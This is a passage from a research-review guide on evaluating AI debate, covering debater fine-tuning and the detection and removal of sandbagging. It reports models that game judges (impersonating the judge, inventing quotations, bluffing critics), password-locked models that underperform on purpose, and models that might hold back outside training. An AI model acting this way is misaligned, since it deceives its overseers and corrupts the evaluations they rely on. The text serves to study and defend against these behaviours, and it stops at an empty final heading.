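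Without an answer key, the evaluator can't tell which debater needs the extra drafts, so both must get the same number, N. N should be large enough for the side that improves more slowly as drafts are added. The evaluator can estimate N beforehand on similar questions with known answers, provided the model argues as hard on those as on the real ones.

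## Fine-tuning debaters before the evaluation

Drawing more drafts helps only if the debater already writes the decisive argument sometimes. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, can change how often the debater writes that argument. If training raises the chance per draft from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of sixteen drafts contains it rises from 1.6% to 56%.

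Training can achieve this because it pools experience from many questions. Suppose a debater exposes a misleadingly shortened quotation in one speech in a thousand. This tactic will appear about fifteen times in 15,000 training speeches, and if it tends to win, training will make the debater more likely to use it on every question.

In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers recommend training models to debate before using debates to catch bad behaviour. Evaluators without access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service have to settle for best-of-N, a cheaper substitute.

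| Method | Data | What training favours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised imitation | Speeches by skilled people or models | Writing what the original speaker wrote | Copying a style without the skill, or importing another model's skill |
| Preference training | Pairs of speeches for the same answer, scored by a judge | The speech that convinced the judge more | Learning one judge's tastes from a limited stock of speeches |
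| Reinforcement learning | New debates written during training | Whatever wins the verdict | Finding ways to exploit the judge |

### Imitating good debates

In an early attempt at supervised imitation, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. The model could read only about 4,000 tokens at once, so the team shortened the stories for training and ran the test debates on shorter magazine articles. The fine-tuned model was rated between ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0, but the team found that it still couldn't produce compelling debates or follow complicated prompts. The shortened stories may have contributed to this, because training on a speech that quotes a missing passage teaches the model to quote lines it can't see.

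The same team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. Training it on the correct answers made it more accurate, but training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it less accurate, which suggests that a model can learn the form of an argument without learning the reasoning behind it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. The researchers mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions and answers so that it wouldn't forget how to follow instructions. People wrote 564 of the speeches, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other 2,010, each the best of 32 drafts. Imitating GPT-4-Turbo's speeches is a sensible way to build a strong debater, but some of what Llama learned was the skill of a much stronger model. An evaluator who wants to know what Llama itself can do could have it imitate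 its own best drafts instead.

### Learning from judged speeches

The second step was preference training. The model debated a copy of itself for two rounds. One debater, the target, wrote two alternative speeches each time it spoke, so each debate branched into four transcripts. A judge read each transcript and gave its confidence in the target's answer. Each second-round speech received the judge's confidence for its transcript as its score, and each first-round speech received the average for the two transcripts that contained it. This produced three pairs of speeches per debate. The researchers ran a debate for each side of 1,252 questions, which gave them 7,512 pairs. They then repeated the process once with the improved model.

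Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to write the better speech in each pair. The standard version treats every pair as a clear win for one speech. Here the researchers let the judge's confidence decide how strong the preference should be. If r₁ and r₂ are the confidence scores of two speeches, the target probability of preferring the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

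The target is 80% for scores of 0.80 and 0.60 but only 52% for scores of 0.61 and 0.60, so the model learns very little from near-ties.

The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, read test debates on 433 questions about stories that did not appear in the training transcripts. The debater trained only by imitation won 31% of its debates against the average training checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and the fully trained debater won 67%. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the imitation-only one. Accuracy rose both on questions the imitation-only model would have answered incorrectly and on those it would have answered correctly. Training also made consultants more convincing, raising their win rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

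The debater's two win rates are about 260 Elo points apart. Debate accuracy averaged 77% across checkpoints, and around that level a rise of 4 percentage points corresponds to only about 40 more Elo points of advantage for the truth. By this rough calculation, training made the debater much better at defending both true and false answers, with a slightly larger gain for true ones. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the improvement, because the margin of error on the difference between two accuracies near 77% is almost six percentage points when each comes from a separate set of 433 debates.

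The trained debater's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words, but it had not clearly learned to rebut its opponent. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Its accuracy was the same in one-round debates, which leave no room for a reply, as in two-round debates. A debater can therefore win much more often and still lack the skill of refuting a lie, on which the original case for debate rests.

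### Reinforcement learning from the verdict

Preference training trains the model on a fixed set of speeches from its earlier versions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new debates throughout training, so each improvement builds on the last. This lets a debater move further from its original behaviour, towards either better arguments or tricks.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early experiment in which researchers trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and its reward was the judge's log score for its own answer minus the log score for the opposing answer. Training on 1,586 questions raised the debaters' ratings on 500 new ones, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' strength. In one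 version, the researchers also trained the judge, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. An evaluator who wants to measure the debaters should keep the judge fixed, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the judge's improvement or the debaters' raised the accuracy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* applies reinforcement learning to a much more capable model, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers compared this setup with training the solver against the judge without a critic, and with training the solver on the correct answers.

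| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy of its solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent. More strikingly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, but fell without one, even though the judge gave higher and higher rewards.

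The solver that trained alone learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained through debate didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

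The paper contrasts its results with those of a concurrent 2026 project that also trained debaters on mathematics against a weaker judge. That project used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, as the debater and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Its solutions also became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The Gemini team points out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in the easier dataset, and suspects that this is why the other researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The projects also differed in their judges and in how they restricted the critic, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results.

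### Critics that learn to beat the judge

In the Qwen project, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution and received no penalty for false accusations.

The Gemini critic had the same incentive. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. With a limit, it often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply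 to the critique made this weak judge more reliable, although the solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

The Gemini researchers can tolerate a lying critic because they train debaters to get a better solver, and in deployment they would keep only the solver's first solution. An evaluator needs the debate's verdict, so a critic that wins by bluffing ruins the result even if it has helped to train an excellent solver.

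This kind of training also prepares a debater poorly to argue the dishonest side, because the solver chooses its own answer and the easiest way to win is usually to be right. When the researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. An evaluator who wants a debater to defend assigned falsehoods needs to assign them during training too, as the Claude 2 and Llama experiments did.

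Reinforcement learning can also fail to produce useful arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a debate in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The players exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and what the players learn in training, and don't think scale alone explains the failure. Still, results from such a small model are weak evidence about the models that evaluators now test.

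### Which model the verdict describes

After fine-tuning, the debater is no longer exactly the model under test. A high win rate shows that the original model can reach that level with the same training, but the original may argue less well when people use it.

Fine-tuning makes the debater different from the original model, but as with a helpful-only model, this matters little when the evaluator wants to answer a question or test the debate protocol. The fine-tuned version can also help estimate how dangerous the model's persuasion could become, as long as a user or someone who stole the model could train it in a similar way. To rank models, the evaluator needs to train each one on the same data with a comparable amount of computing. Even then, the ranking partly reflects how easily each model learns to debate.

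There is no sharp line between drawing out an ability and teaching a new one. On the mathematics problems, the Gemini solver started slightly below its judge's score of about 67% and overtook it after a little training. The researchers take this as a sign that the solver already had the ability. Plotting ratings against the amount of training can help distinguish the two cases. A steep early rise suggests that the model mainly needed practice with the format, whereas slow gains over a long run look more like new learning. The source of the data matters too. Self-play adds no speeches from outside the model, although the judge's preferences still shape what the model learns.

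Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other things. It may have made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at following complicated prompts. If the fine-tuned debater loses to the original, the evaluator should use the original and record that the training failed. A failed training run doesn't show how well the original can argue at its best.

### A judge the debater has not trained against

As with best-of-N, the final verdicts should come from a judge that wasn't used to strengthen the debaters, even if the evaluation uses new questions. When the Gemini team cut the training set to 20% of its size, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them did. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

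The results for the Llama debaters are somewhat reassuring. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the debates, without fine-tuning it. Across checkpoints, the debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. But the correlation shows only that the two judges agreed on which checkpoints were better, and it could be just as high if the debaters had improved much less with GPT-4o. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo also come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses.

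More rounds may help when a debater has adapted to its judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges. Where selecting arguments for one judge led to over-fitting, longer debates reduced it. The experiments selected from sampled arguments rather than training the debaters, so reinforcement learning might still find tricks that work in longer debates.

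### When one side gains more

Training may improve one side more than the other, and a debater's overall rating won't show it. Take the earlier example, in which the truth is worth 100 Elo points and the judge is right 64% of the time. In each of these invented cases, training raises the debater's average rating by 100 points:

| Gain on the honest side | Gain on the dishonest side | Judge accuracy after training |
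|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 50 | 76% |
| 50 | 150 | 50% |

Accuracy can fall even when fine-tuning has gone well. If honesty training had left the model reluctant to defend falsehoods, the dishonest side had more room to improve, and the earlier 64% was too high. But the result is misleading if fine-tuning stopped while one side was still improving, or if only one side learned to exploit the judge.

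Both sides need the same number of training debates, but that doesn't guarantee equal progress. If the honest side wins most of the time, even a good speech for the dishonest side will usually lose. Training should therefore compare each speech with other speeches for the same answer, as the Llama experiment did with its pairs, so that the best speech for an answer counts as a success even when that answer has no chance of winning.

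Self-play win rates may stay level while both sides improve, so the Gemini team pitted saved versions of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic in debates. The solver seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training, but the critic only until about 25%.

The critic had probably not reached the limit of its ability. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Perhaps the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change, which can stall a debater's progress.

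It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both, within the margin of error. The Gemini team's preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than training without a critic. Both results concern the solver's accuracy. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is more relevant to evaluation because it found that judge accuracy suffered considerably when one side was rated much higher than the other. An evaluator should therefore train both the solver and the critic.

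### A procedure for evaluators

1. Divide the questions into three sets, for training, for choosing a checkpoint and for the final test. Questions about the same story or document belong in the same set.
2. Choose one judge for training and another, preferably from a different developer, for the final test. Keep both fixed, and never use the second judge's verdicts to choose a prompt or a checkpoint.
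3. Before training, rate the original model separately on the honest and dishonest sides against a fixed group of opponents, and count its concessions.
4. If the model struggles with the format, start with a short period of imitation, using its own best drafts where possible. Then train it to defend both answers to every question, with a word limit and a penalty for exceeding it.
5. Make saved versions debate one another, and stop only when neither side is still improving. A third judge can check that the improvement doesn't depend on the training judge.
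6. Repeat the ratings from step 3 with the fine-tuned model, using the same opponents and the final judge. Run the original model with the same number of drafts per argument, so that extra sampling doesn't look like a benefit of training.
7. Read a sample of debates that each side won, including those the judge decided correctly, and look for invented evidence, claims about what the judge thinks and sudden reversals in the last speech.

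The evaluator should publish judge accuracy for both the original and the fine-tuned debaters, and the change in each side's rating. For example, if the dishonest side gained 150 points and accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, readers can see that the original result depended on the dishonest debater arguing poorly. If the rating gains disappear with the new judge, the fine-tuned debaters' results shouldn't replace those from the original debaters.

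## Testing for deliberate holding back

A sandbagging debater may withhold its strongest arguments during fine-tuning as well as from every sampled draft. An evaluator who suspects this can look for evidence of it, or can train the model in a way that should remove any sandbagging without checking for it first. So far, removal has worked better than detection, but nearly all the experiments used models that researchers had built to hold back, on questions with known answers.

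### No answer key for arguments

On a multiple-choice test, deliberate failure is sometimes obvious. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. If it gets only 10, about 3.5 standard deviations below that, it almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A careful sandbagger would aim for a believable score, and the evaluator may not know the model's real ability well enough to tell that the score is too low. For this reason, *Propensities Please* (2026) checks whether a model is inclined to underperform when it believes that a high score would lead its developers to modify it, rather than trying to catch underperformance on a particular test.

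Debates offer even fewer reference points. The evaluator may know the correct answer, but nobody knows the best argument a debater could have made for its side. There is no maximum score, and no level of argument that corresponds to guessing. A debater that wins 60% of its debates against a fixed opponent may be at its limit, or it may be capable of winning 80%.

An evaluator can test for deliberate holding back by comparing the model's performance on two versions of the same task. *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether a research project is about making AI safer or more capable. A critic could review the same flawed experiment under both descriptions. If it finds the flaw far more often under one of them, lack of ability can't explain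 the difference. But the comparison can only reveal holding back that depends on the detail the evaluator changed.

### Planted and known flaws

Redwood Research also proposes debates in which someone knows a strong argument. A person inserts an error into sound work or chooses work in which people have already found one. The flaw can also be in the opponent's argument. Redwood Research recommends using these debates as training data to push critics to point out such flaws, but an evaluator can use them as a test too.

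A missed flaw is little evidence of holding back unless the evaluator knows the critic could have found it. Suppose the evaluator plants 100 errors, and the critic finds 80 when asked to check the work but raises only 50 in debates. In at least 30 cases, it didn't raise an error it was able to find. There may be an innocent reason, such as a tight word limit or another objection that seemed more persuasive, and the critic's private reasoning may show why. The evaluator should also run debates about the original work, without the planted errors, because a critic that objects to everything will find every planted error.

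A model may hold back on only one side of a debate, so the test should cover both. For a debater defending an answer, the test can replace the planted flaw with a decisive piece of evidence that a person has found beforehand, such as the key line in a hidden story.

A critic that raises all of 60 planted flaws probably misses fewer than 5% of similar flaws (at the 95% confidence level). But the test doesn't measure how often the critic misses flaws that people can't find, and debate is most useful for catching those. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes the same limit for training. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations should bring a model up to the demonstrator's level, or to the best level it can imitate if that is lower. Training on objections written by people therefore ensures, at most, that the model's objections are as good as theirs.

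Planted flaws also lose much of their value if the model can recognise them. Suppose a critic withholds 40% of the serious objections it finds in real work, but recognises nine out of ten planted flaws and always reports those. It then withholds only 4% of the planted flaws, or two in a test of 50, which look like ordinary mistakes. Training on planted flaws has the same weakness, because the model could learn which situations come up in the training data and stop holding back only there.

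The model under test may easily recognise planted flaws. An inserted error can look out of place in otherwise careful work, and if the error comes from a published paper, the model may have read the correction during training. It would be better to use real mistakes from similar work by people or other models that never became public. A second model can then try to tell the planted flaws from naturally occurring ones. The model under test shouldn't do this check, since it could pretend to fail.

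On the other hand, a model that wants to keep its secret through training has to recognise planted flaws almost perfectly. Redwood Research imagines a critic that withholds an objection because it thinks no person could have found it, when a person had planted the flaw. Training then pushes the critic to report that flaw, and might also make it report other objections it had considered safe to withhold. Redwood Research didn't test this on debaters. In its earlier experiments on models trained to underperform, demonstrations usually restored the hidden ability, even on different kinds of questions. Reinforcement learning restored it at only a moderate pace, which is some evidence against the idea that one mistake of this kind quickly leads to many others.

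### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether people can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a hidden password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five tests (programming, science, reasoning, hacking and tic-tac-toe).

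In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
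| Oak | Underperformed on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

A classification counted as correct only if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The thresholds probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

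Prompting was the main reason for the team's early mistakes. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and expected sandbaggers to improve more than benign models. But many prompts helped the benign models just as much, and Cedar improved less than some of them did. The team also misjudged Yew, which was a copy of a small model they already had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They assumed Yew was more capable than the small model, so they found its repeated mistakes suspicious. Anyone who suspects a debater of holding back because they expected better arguments could make the same error.

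Training worked much better. The blue team fully restored Cedar's performance by fine-tuning the model on a single transcript in which a stronger model solved one of the test's problems. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

The same training also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Oak was a real sandbagger, but its password raised its score by only 13 points, so the size of a gain can be misleading too. An improvement after training therefore shows that the first result was too low, but not that the model was holding back on purpose.

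Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend training models on the evaluation's tasks. Redwood Research is also pessimistic about getting conclusive evidence of sandbagging or doing much with it. This is fairly good news for a debate evaluator, since the verdict depends on how well the debaters argue, not on why they argued badly before.

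The recovery from one demonstration is only partly reassuring, because researchers had built the models to hold back, as in the experiments Roger relied on, and the tests had clear right answers. For open-ended work, it may be impossible to write a good enough demonstration.

### Interventions inside the model

Researchers have also tried to restore hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared these numbers when a model answered honestly and when it held back. The average difference gave them a direction associated with sandbagging. They then let the model try to sandbag, but at one layer they reset its position along that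 direction to the honest value. They measured recovery as

R = (a_edited − a_sandbagging) / (a_honest − a_sandbagging),

where each a is the model's accuracy in that condition. R is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if it restores full accuracy.

The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed in all 15 runs on models whose training had spread the sandbagging across many layers. A second method, which inserts stored internal activity from a prompt containing the password, restored full accuracy in those models too. Activity from a wrong password also worked if that password looked similar enough to the real one.

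*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. When four larger models followed instructions to deliberately underperform, groups of heads that normally worked together became less coordinated. Switching off the heads that changed most restored some of the lost accuracy, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models answered honestly. The researchers then trained small adjustments to those heads on correct demonstrations and compared this with other methods on two password-locked versions of Mistral, an open model.

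| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on demonstrations | 28% | 18% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| Training only the selected heads | 52% | 52% |

Here ordinary fine-tuning recovered little accuracy and a simple prompt did well, the opposite of what happened in the auditing games. Which method works seems to depend on how the model came to hold back. An evaluator won't know that in advance, so it makes sense to try several methods and use whichever produces the strongest debater.

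It is unclear how well the internal methods would work in a debate. They need access to the model's weights, and the researchers could compare honest and sandbagging behaviour because they controlled when each occurred. Tan and colleagues leave open whether their edit could work without an honest run to copy. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model shows a restored ability by choosing the right letter. In a debate, the evaluator would have to check whether the edited model wins more often than the original against the same opponent.

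### Learning from weaker supervision

Training on good demonstrations requires someone who can produce them. A debate usually has only a weak judge, so it matters whether weak supervision can also remove sandbagging.

Outside debate, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to avoid high-reward behaviour on certain tasks can resist reinforcement learning on those tasks while still learning on others. The researchers then fine-tuned one of these models, which had 14 billion parameters, on programming solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model. This restored its full ability in about 100 training steps, even in a version that reinforcement learning had failed to improve. A weaker model can therefore provide useful demonstrations. But the researchers kept only its high-quality solutions, which automatic tests can identify when the task is programming.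 In a debate, the only such filter is the judge, whose reliability is in question.

Weak demonstrations might also be useful as a first step, if a few imperfect examples make the model try better arguments that reinforcement learning can then reward. Ryd and colleagues (2026) train on weak demonstrations first, then use reinforcement learning. Redwood Research had earlier tried something similar, training a strong model that was underperforming on a few demonstrations of middling quality. The model ended up hardly better than the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning afterwards seemed to work better than it would have without them, but the results were inconclusive.

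### When a weak judge lets a critic off

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues published two experiments on removing sandbagging through debate training. In the first, which concerns the judge, one model answered exam questions, lying on half of them, and a critic said whether it agreed. The critic was Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had first trained to defer to the other model on health questions. They used only questions the critic could answer correctly on its own, so it wasn't deferring out of ignorance.

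The researchers then used reinforcement learning to undo this habit. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, except when the critic accepted a lie about health. The judge penalised that with probability c and otherwise gave the full reward by mistake. On average, accepting such a lie earned

1 − c,

while objecting to it always earned 1. Objecting was therefore the better policy with every judge. But with a perfect judge (c = 1) it was better by a full point, and with the weakest (c = 0.1) by only a tenth of a point.

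The original model caught 56% of the health lies, and the critic that had learned to defer caught 8%. After 6,380 training steps with a perfect judge, that critic caught about 74% and was still improving. An otherwise identical critic that had never learned to defer had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap widened steadily as the judge got weaker. The critic recovered slightly less with two real language models as judges than with simulated judges that caught the same share of lies. Brown and colleagues suggest that a real judge may keep missing the same lies, so that deferring on those questions is always safe, but they didn't test this.

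A weaker judge in this experiment both reduces the average penalty and makes it more random, so the results can't show which of the two slows recovery. The researchers think the smaller penalty is the more likely cause. The setup was also easier on the critic than a real debate, because the judge never punished a correct objection. A judge who sometimes did would give the critic even less reason to object.

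### When training on other topics does not help

The second experiment used full debates between two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the researchers had first trained to give wrong answers on every subject. During reinforcement learning, the researchers prompted both debaters to underperform on health questions but to answer normally on everything else. About 14% of the training debates were on health questions.

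Accuracy recovered to near the original model's level on subjects other than health, but it recovered much more slowly on health questions, especially in longer debates. The debaters agreed with each other less on health questions than on other subjects, which suggests they weren't colluding to mislead the judge, even though it looked that way. They also sandbagged clumsily, often revealing why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge penalised them for it. Using a different judge made little difference, unlike in the first experiment.

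The researchers found the explanation by changing the mix of training questions.

| Share of health questions in training | Debaters told to underperform on health | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Health accuracy barely improves | Health improves almost as fast as other subjects |
| About 14% | Health improves much more slowly than other subjects | Both improve quickly |
| Half | Both improve at the same, slower rate | Both improve quickly |

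Normally, what the debaters learned on other subjects carried over to health almost perfectly. When they were told to underperform, it hardly carried over at all, so their health answers improved only through practice on health questions, which made up only 14% of the training. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. They suggest that a debater that starts by thinking about how to underperform is then reasoning in a context its other training never covered. Having the debaters write a haiku before answering health questions didn't have this effect, so starting differently isn't enough to cause it.

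In a companion post, Brown and colleagues list five conditions that must all hold for reinforcement learning to remove an unwanted behaviour directly. Training has to include situations that bring out the behaviour, the model has to act differently sometimes, acting differently has to change the reward, the reward has to change the model, and that change has to carry over to new cases. In the second experiment only the last condition failed, even though the debaters were bad at sandbagging. Brown and colleagues also warn that penalising clumsy attempts may teach a model to hide them better.

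The auditing games produced a similar pattern. Training Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, usually also improved its scores on tests it wasn't trained on, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score. Both results suggest that a model's recovery on general questions is poor evidence that it has stopped holding back on a particular topic.

The debate experiments used small models and exam questions, and didn't test any realistic countermeasures. The second experiment measured whether the first debater gave the right answer, not how well it argued. In every debate, its debaters also saw an instruction to underperform. A model that holds back for its own reasons might stop doing so everywhere once training changes those reasons, or it might be harder to change.

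### When nobody knows the affected topic

Evaluators should train debaters on questions like those in the evaluation, with enough practice on every topic. If the evaluation is about errors in medical studies, the training debates should be about errors in other medical studies. Good results on mathematics or general knowledge wouldn't be a substitute for this training.

This is straightforward when the evaluator suspects a particular topic. Often the evaluator won't suspect one, and a model could hold back on something other than a topic, such as any question that mentions a certain company. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they could fix their training mix only because they had chosen the affected questions themselves. They also note that demonstrations require the evaluator to know the affected questions well enough to place examples on or near them.

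Drawing training questions from the same source as the evaluation questions helps somewhat, because anything common enough to distort many verdicts will also come up often in training. But rare topics would still get few debates. Brown's team ran about 33,000 training debates, so the half-and-half mix included roughly 16,000 on health. In a run of that length, a topic that makes up 2% of the questions would get only about 650. Giving it 16,000 would require a run 25 times as long.

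How much this matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a model holds back on 2% of the questions, overall judge accuracy can't change by more than two percentage points. An evaluator who only wants to know how well debate works on average can accept that. But if those 2% are the questions about whether the model has sabotaged research, they may be the only ones that matter, and a good average would hide the problem.

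The evaluator can divide the questions into many groups, by topic, difficulty, apparent purpose and assigned side, and give each group the same amount of training. Comparing the results may then show that one group lags behind. Another check, which the debate experiments suggest but which takes more resources, is to leave one group out of training and see whether the model's performance on it improves along with the rest. If it doesn't, the model needs training on that group too. Failure to improve isn't proof of sandbagging, though, because some skills don't transfer. Even for Cedar, practice at tic-tac-toe didn't help with the other tests. The check is also uninformative if the model was already arguing at full strength on the other groups, since there would be no improvement to carry over.

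Other models can help even when no one knows what a debater is holding back. Redwood Research suggests letting several different models attempt the same task and training all of them on the best attempt. If one debater avoids the strongest objection to a medical study and another raises it, the first learns from the second. The objection stays hidden only if all of the models avoid it. This method works less well when it is obvious to every model which arguments to avoid, and it still relies on a judge who can recognise the best attempt.

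None of this helps if the model can tell when it is in training. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might then perform well in training, leaving nothing to correct, and hold back again afterwards. The model could recognize training from questions with easily checked answers, or from text in the conversation that it would not have written itself. Training debates should therefore look as much like the final debates as possible.

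### The exploration guarantee

Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration guarantee" for the evidence their safety case needs against exploration hacking. This evidence has to show that the debaters are not missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. A win rate that has stopped rising could mean that training is complete, but it could also mean that the debaters are avoiding their best arguments, so it isn't enough evidence.

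Suppose a debater levels off at winning 60% of its debates, but could win 75% against the same opponent by raising a certain kind of objection. With a reward of 1 for each win, it is giving up 0.15 per debate. The guarantee would have to show that no such large gain remains. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because it doesn't require defining scheming or proving what the model intends. The guarantee is the same whether the debater is hiding the objection or has never thought of it.

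They list several ways of getting such evidence, and don't consider any of them reliable yet:

- Sample many arguments from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate what the debater should achieve with more training. If the debater does worse, something is wrong. If it does as well, it could still be capable of much more than the trusted model.
- Hold one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not exploration hacking. This assumes that the opponent explores properly, which is doubtful if it is a copy of the same model.
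- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Examine the weights for signs that a small amount of extra training data would greatly increase the reward.

They expect a solution to need new methods for looking inside models. They also point out that the guarantee is worth much less if the judge is unreliable.

An evaluation without training can't guarantee that a debater is arguing as well as it can, because reward has had no chance to reinforce better strategies. The evaluator can still search for stronger arguments by sampling more drafts, asking other models or consulting experts. Finding one shows that the debater didn't make the strongest case available. If the search finds none, the debater may have done its best, or it may be holding back an argument that nobody else has thought of.

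Training the debaters before the evaluation narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because the training may have missed the same arguments. The debaters could also change their behaviour once training stops. Buhl and colleagues address this by training the model for as long as it is in use, so that it never reaches a stage where holding back carries no penalty. An evaluation lacks this safeguard because the weights stay fixed during the debates that count.

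## Deciding whether the debaters were strong enough to report a verdict

An evaluator can't prove that a debater had no better argument, but can look for signs that it did. Before reporting a verdict, the evaluator should compare each side's ratings, plot judge accuracy against the effort spent on the debaters, repeat the debates with other models, and test how well the judge does alone. A bad result on any of these checks is a reason to withhold the verdict, though some weaknesses will go undetected even if all the results are good. The evaluator should decide what counts as a bad result before running the debates, because it is tempting to explain one away afterwards.

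### Ratings for each side

An evaluator can still report a verdict when the dishonest side has a low rating, since wrong answers ought to be harder to defend, but should first check whether another debater could defend them better. Suppose a debater has a rating of 100 when it defends correct answers and 0 when it defends wrong ones, so the judge is right 64% of the time. If a rival model, or a fine-tuned version of the same one, gets a rating of 100 for wrong answers against the same opponents, the judge's expected accuracy drops to 50%. The evaluator should then rerun the debates with the stronger dishonest debater before claiming that the judge can recognise the truth. If the rival's rating is only 20, accuracy drops to 61%, which may not matter.

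The same comparison works for the honest side. If a rival argues that side better, the reported accuracy is too low. Evaluators should also withhold the verdict when debaters concede many debates, because the judge gets those debates right without a contest.

Ratings can't reveal a weakness that every available model shares. They also average over many questions, so a highly rated debater may still argue badly on the topic that matters.

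### Accuracy against effort

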